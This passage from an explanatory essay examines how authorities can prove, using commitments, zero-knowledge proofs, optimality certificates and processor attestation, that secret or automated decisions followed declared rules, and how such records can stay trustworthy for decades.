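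The proof establishes that the declared program, given the committed data and seed, produced the committed output. The department could have issued a valid proof for the faulty 2011 lottery, even though that lottery was unlawful, because the program that failed to shuffle was the one the department meant to use, and it did select the winners.

The early commitment would still have helped, because auditors would have known exactly which program to examine and had time to examine it. Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to check that the committed source code follows the law. In a lottery, the department could also publish a simple rule, such as hashing each application with the seed and ranking the applications by the result. The proof would then show that the winners followed from a rule that everyone could read.

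The proof also doesn't show that the applications are genuine. An official could add fake applicants before the commitment and later give their winning places to friends. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from verifiable voting to rule this out, but warn that doing so is not simple.

A proof can cover more than the program's output. For instance, the program could decide each case again with the applicant's gender reversed, and the proof could show that the result stayed the same. This would rule out direct use of gender, but not the use of other facts closely linked to it.

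The proof also doesn't show that an outcome is optimal. A court could issue a valid proof for Anna and Ben's 17–13 division, and a solver that wrongly skips the best outcome could also produce a valid proof. To prove optimality, the authority must show in zero knowledge that it has a feasible outcome and a certificate that a checker would accept, such as a proof log. It then doesn't matter which solver found the outcome, unless several outcomes are equally good. In that case, the supervisor also needs evidence that the authority followed its declared rule for choosing between them.

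### What secret proofs of optimality cost

The hard part of such a proof is showing that no better outcome exists. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that does this for problems written as logical conditions. As with a proof log, the authority adds the condition that an outcome must be better than the one it chose, then proves that no outcome satisfies all the conditions.

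The system checks a proof made of small steps. For example, suppose that either Anna gets the car or Ben gets the piano, and that either Anna doesn't get the car or the couple sells the house. Then either Ben gets the piano or the couple sells the house. The proof continues this way until it reaches a contradiction.

To hide the steps, the system turns each condition into a polynomial with one root for each of its parts. If "Anna gets the car" has the number 3 and "Ben gets the piano" has the number 5, the first condition becomes (X − 3)(X − 5). Each logical step becomes an equation between products of polynomials. If the two sides of an equation are different polynomials of degree 100, they agree for at most 100 values of X. A false equation therefore has at most a one in 10²⁸ chance of passing a test at a value picked at random from 10³⁰ possible values. The test works on committed polynomials,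 so the supervisor sees only the number of steps and the size of the largest condition.

Luo and colleagues used the system to check proofs that computer programs were free of particular errors. Proofs about Linux and Windows drivers took less than five minutes each. Larger proofs, about programs that calculate with decimal numbers, took between three minutes and just over three hours, but the system ran out of memory on one with 600,000 steps.

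*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov et al., 2026) reduced the memory needed. Solvers often combine many conditions in one step, but the older system had to split this into steps with two conditions each and commit to every intermediate result. The new version rearranges the proof into chains of equal length. Fixing that length in advance matters because choosing it to suit a particular proof, or running the system on the same proof with several lengths, could reveal something about the proof.

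Karthikeyan and colleagues tested both versions on 510 proofs from problems in a 2002 solver competition, with limits of 32 gigabytes of memory and 25,000 seconds (almost seven hours). The older version verified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. The new version verified 357 with chains of 16 steps. Chains of 32 steps saved more memory but took longer, and the new version verified only 339 with them. The solver had needed at most an hour for each problem, and ordinary checkers can now often verify such proofs faster than solvers find them. They chose problems from 2002 because newer ones usually have much larger proofs, so the proof for a public body's hard problem could easily exceed these limits.

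Both versions are also interactive, like the example with three channels. The supervisor is convinced because they chose the random tests, but a recording would convince nobody else, since the two sides could have agreed on the tests beforehand. To convince the public, an authority needs a proof that works without interaction. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe one alternative, ZK-ProVer, which takes much less of the supervisor's time but in some tests needed about ten times as much memory to produce the proof.

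Proofs take far less computation for linear problems without yes-or-no choices. If such a problem has a best outcome, its rules can always be multiplied and added to give a bound equal to that outcome, so the multipliers form a short certificate. In *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, Angel, Blumberg and colleagues use this fact to prove optimality in zero knowledge in as little as a tenth of a second, more than 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches. *Zero Knowledge Verification of Transaction Guides for P2P Energy Trading* (2026) applies similar conditions to electricity sales between people on a local network. The proof shows that the published limits on their trades are the optimal solution of a linear problem that accounts for voltages and line capacity. Deciding which power stations to start is harder, because those are yes-or-no choices and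 their certificates can be enormous.

Public bodies have so far made little use of these methods for administrative decisions, and the main examples from government are in elections. Swiss Post's internet voting system, which several cantons have used in trials, includes zero-knowledge proofs that officials mixed and decrypted the votes correctly. In 2019, before a new version came into use, Vanessa Teague and two other researchers found a flaw in how that version made commitments. The flaw would have let an insider change votes and still produce a proof that passed. The researchers were able to find it because Swiss Post had released the source code for inspection. An authority that keeps its decision program secret should therefore still publish the software that makes and checks the proofs.

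### Secret programs and secret laws

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in many areas of law, someone who has to prove a fact must either reveal far more than that fact or give up on proving it. In one of its examples, the data firm TargetSmart showed its source code and client information to a potential investor, who allegedly passed them on to TargetSmart's main competitor. A confidentiality agreement let TargetSmart sue, but it could not make the information secret again.

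Bamberger and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to confirm which algorithm a government authority used, whether it has a certain property, and whether private data meet some condition. In Houston, SAS could have committed to its secret program and proved that each teacher's score followed from it. Each teacher could then have checked the data about their own pupils. But without knowing the method, they still could not have judged whether it measured good teaching.

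A zero-knowledge proof would not have satisfied the Italian court that ruled on the assignment of teachers, because it can show that an authority followed a secret rule without revealing what the rule is. The method fits better where the rule is public and only the personal data are secret, as in school choice under deferred acceptance. If the school authority had to prove that it assigned every place by applying the rule to the committed rankings, Clara and David would not need to see Emma's ranking. Each applicant would only need to check that the authority had recorded their own ranking correctly.

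Angel and colleagues go further and imagine a school whose admissions criteria are secret too. The school commits to the criteria before anyone applies, so it can't change them to suit a donor's child who has just applied. It later proves that it admitted the best applicants by those criteria. But it could still produce this proof if the criteria favoured donors' children in general, and nobody outside the school would know.

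*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to electronic surveillance. US courts often seal surveillance orders so that suspects do not find out about them, which also makes it hard for the public to judge whether anyone is misusing these powers. The paper proposes that judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to what they do and prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent. The courts would also calculate joint statistics without revealing their own figures. For instance, a court with 12 orders could split this number into 40, −35 and 7 and send each part to a different computer. Each computer would add up the parts it receives from all the courts, and the three sums added together would give the national total. In tests, the system was fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

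*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) extends the approach to secret rules. Agencies would keep records that they cannot backdate, and the public could check that the records obey the rules without seeing either. This is better than trusting an agency's word, but people still cannot foresee the consequences of a law they are not allowed to read.

Secrecy can also be reasonable in an auction. A seller's minimum price may reveal its costs, but if the seller keeps the price secret, buyers have to trust that it will not change after they bid. Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a manuscript, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) prove that a seller does not need a trusted third party. The seller commits to the auction's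 rules and proves that they have certain properties, for example that bidders do best by stating what the goods are worth to them. After the bids are in, the seller proves that the result follows from the rules, without ever having to make them public.

A proof that the declared program ran would help in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The auctioneer could no longer overstate that bid, because the proof would fail. But the auctioneer could still ask a friend to submit a high bid, just as a lottery official could add invented applicants.

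### Attestation by the processor

A method that needs less computation is to have the processor confirm which program ran. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the authority loads a program, the chip hashes it and runs it in a protected part of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that contains the hash and can also include the program's result. A supervisor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the declared program.

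The program runs at close to its normal speed, so this method can handle a solver that takes hours to produce a power schedule. An attestation leaves open the same questions about the law, the data and optimality as a proof that the program ran. However, the program in the protected memory could be a certificate checker. The attestation would then confirm that the checker had accepted a valid proof of optimality, and the certificate could stay secret.

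The supervisor still has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe. Physical attacks published in 2025 weakened that trust. Researchers with access to a server attached inexpensive equipment to its memory and extracted secret keys from widely used secure processors. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a program that never ran.

Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. This may be acceptable to a company that rents a server and trusts the data centre. But an authority that runs its own server can tamper with it, and the authority is the party the supervisor wants to check. Attestation is more convincing if an independent body houses the machine, or if the authority runs the program on processors from two manufacturers, so that a forger would need keys from both.

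### Records that must last for decades

The cryptography may no longer be secure by the time someone challenges a decision. A prisoner may appeal after 20 years, and a patient may ask decades later why a kidney went to someone else. Canetti and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve and on nobody having enormous computing power.

Such assumptions can change quickly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model (The Record, *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded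 in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

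The lattice attack does not affect commitments made with ordinary hash functions, which do not rely on lattice problems. The unpublished discoveries are harder to judge, and an authority that needs a record to last should plan for its methods to fail. If a commitment method fails in 2050, the authority could then open an old commitment to a different file. But a commitment it opened in 2030, in front of witnesses who kept copies, would still be good evidence. Similarly, a proof or attestation that a court received in 2026 would remain convincing, but one that first appears after the method has failed could be a forgery.

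The date therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the same cryptography. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or the Federal Register, where a string of 64 characters easily fits. The authority can also renew a record by using a newer method to commit to the old file, key and commitment together. It has to do this before the old method fails, which is hard to time if whoever discovers a weakness keeps it secret.

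Failure can also expose private data. No commitment can guarantee both secrecy and permanence against unlimited computing power. A commitment that hides the file perfectly must fit every possible file, so someone with enough computing power could open it to any of them. If it fits only one file, that person could find the file. Goldwasser and Park choose perfect secrecy, which suits medical records because nobody can withdraw a published commitment. The authority then has to renew its commitments to keep them binding.

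A certificate of optimality doesn't have this problem, because it relies on arithmetic. If an archive keeps the input file, the outcome and the proof log, a checker can confirm in 2076 that no better outcome was possible, whatever has happened to cryptography. The archive will still need other evidence to show that the input file is the one the authority used in 2026.
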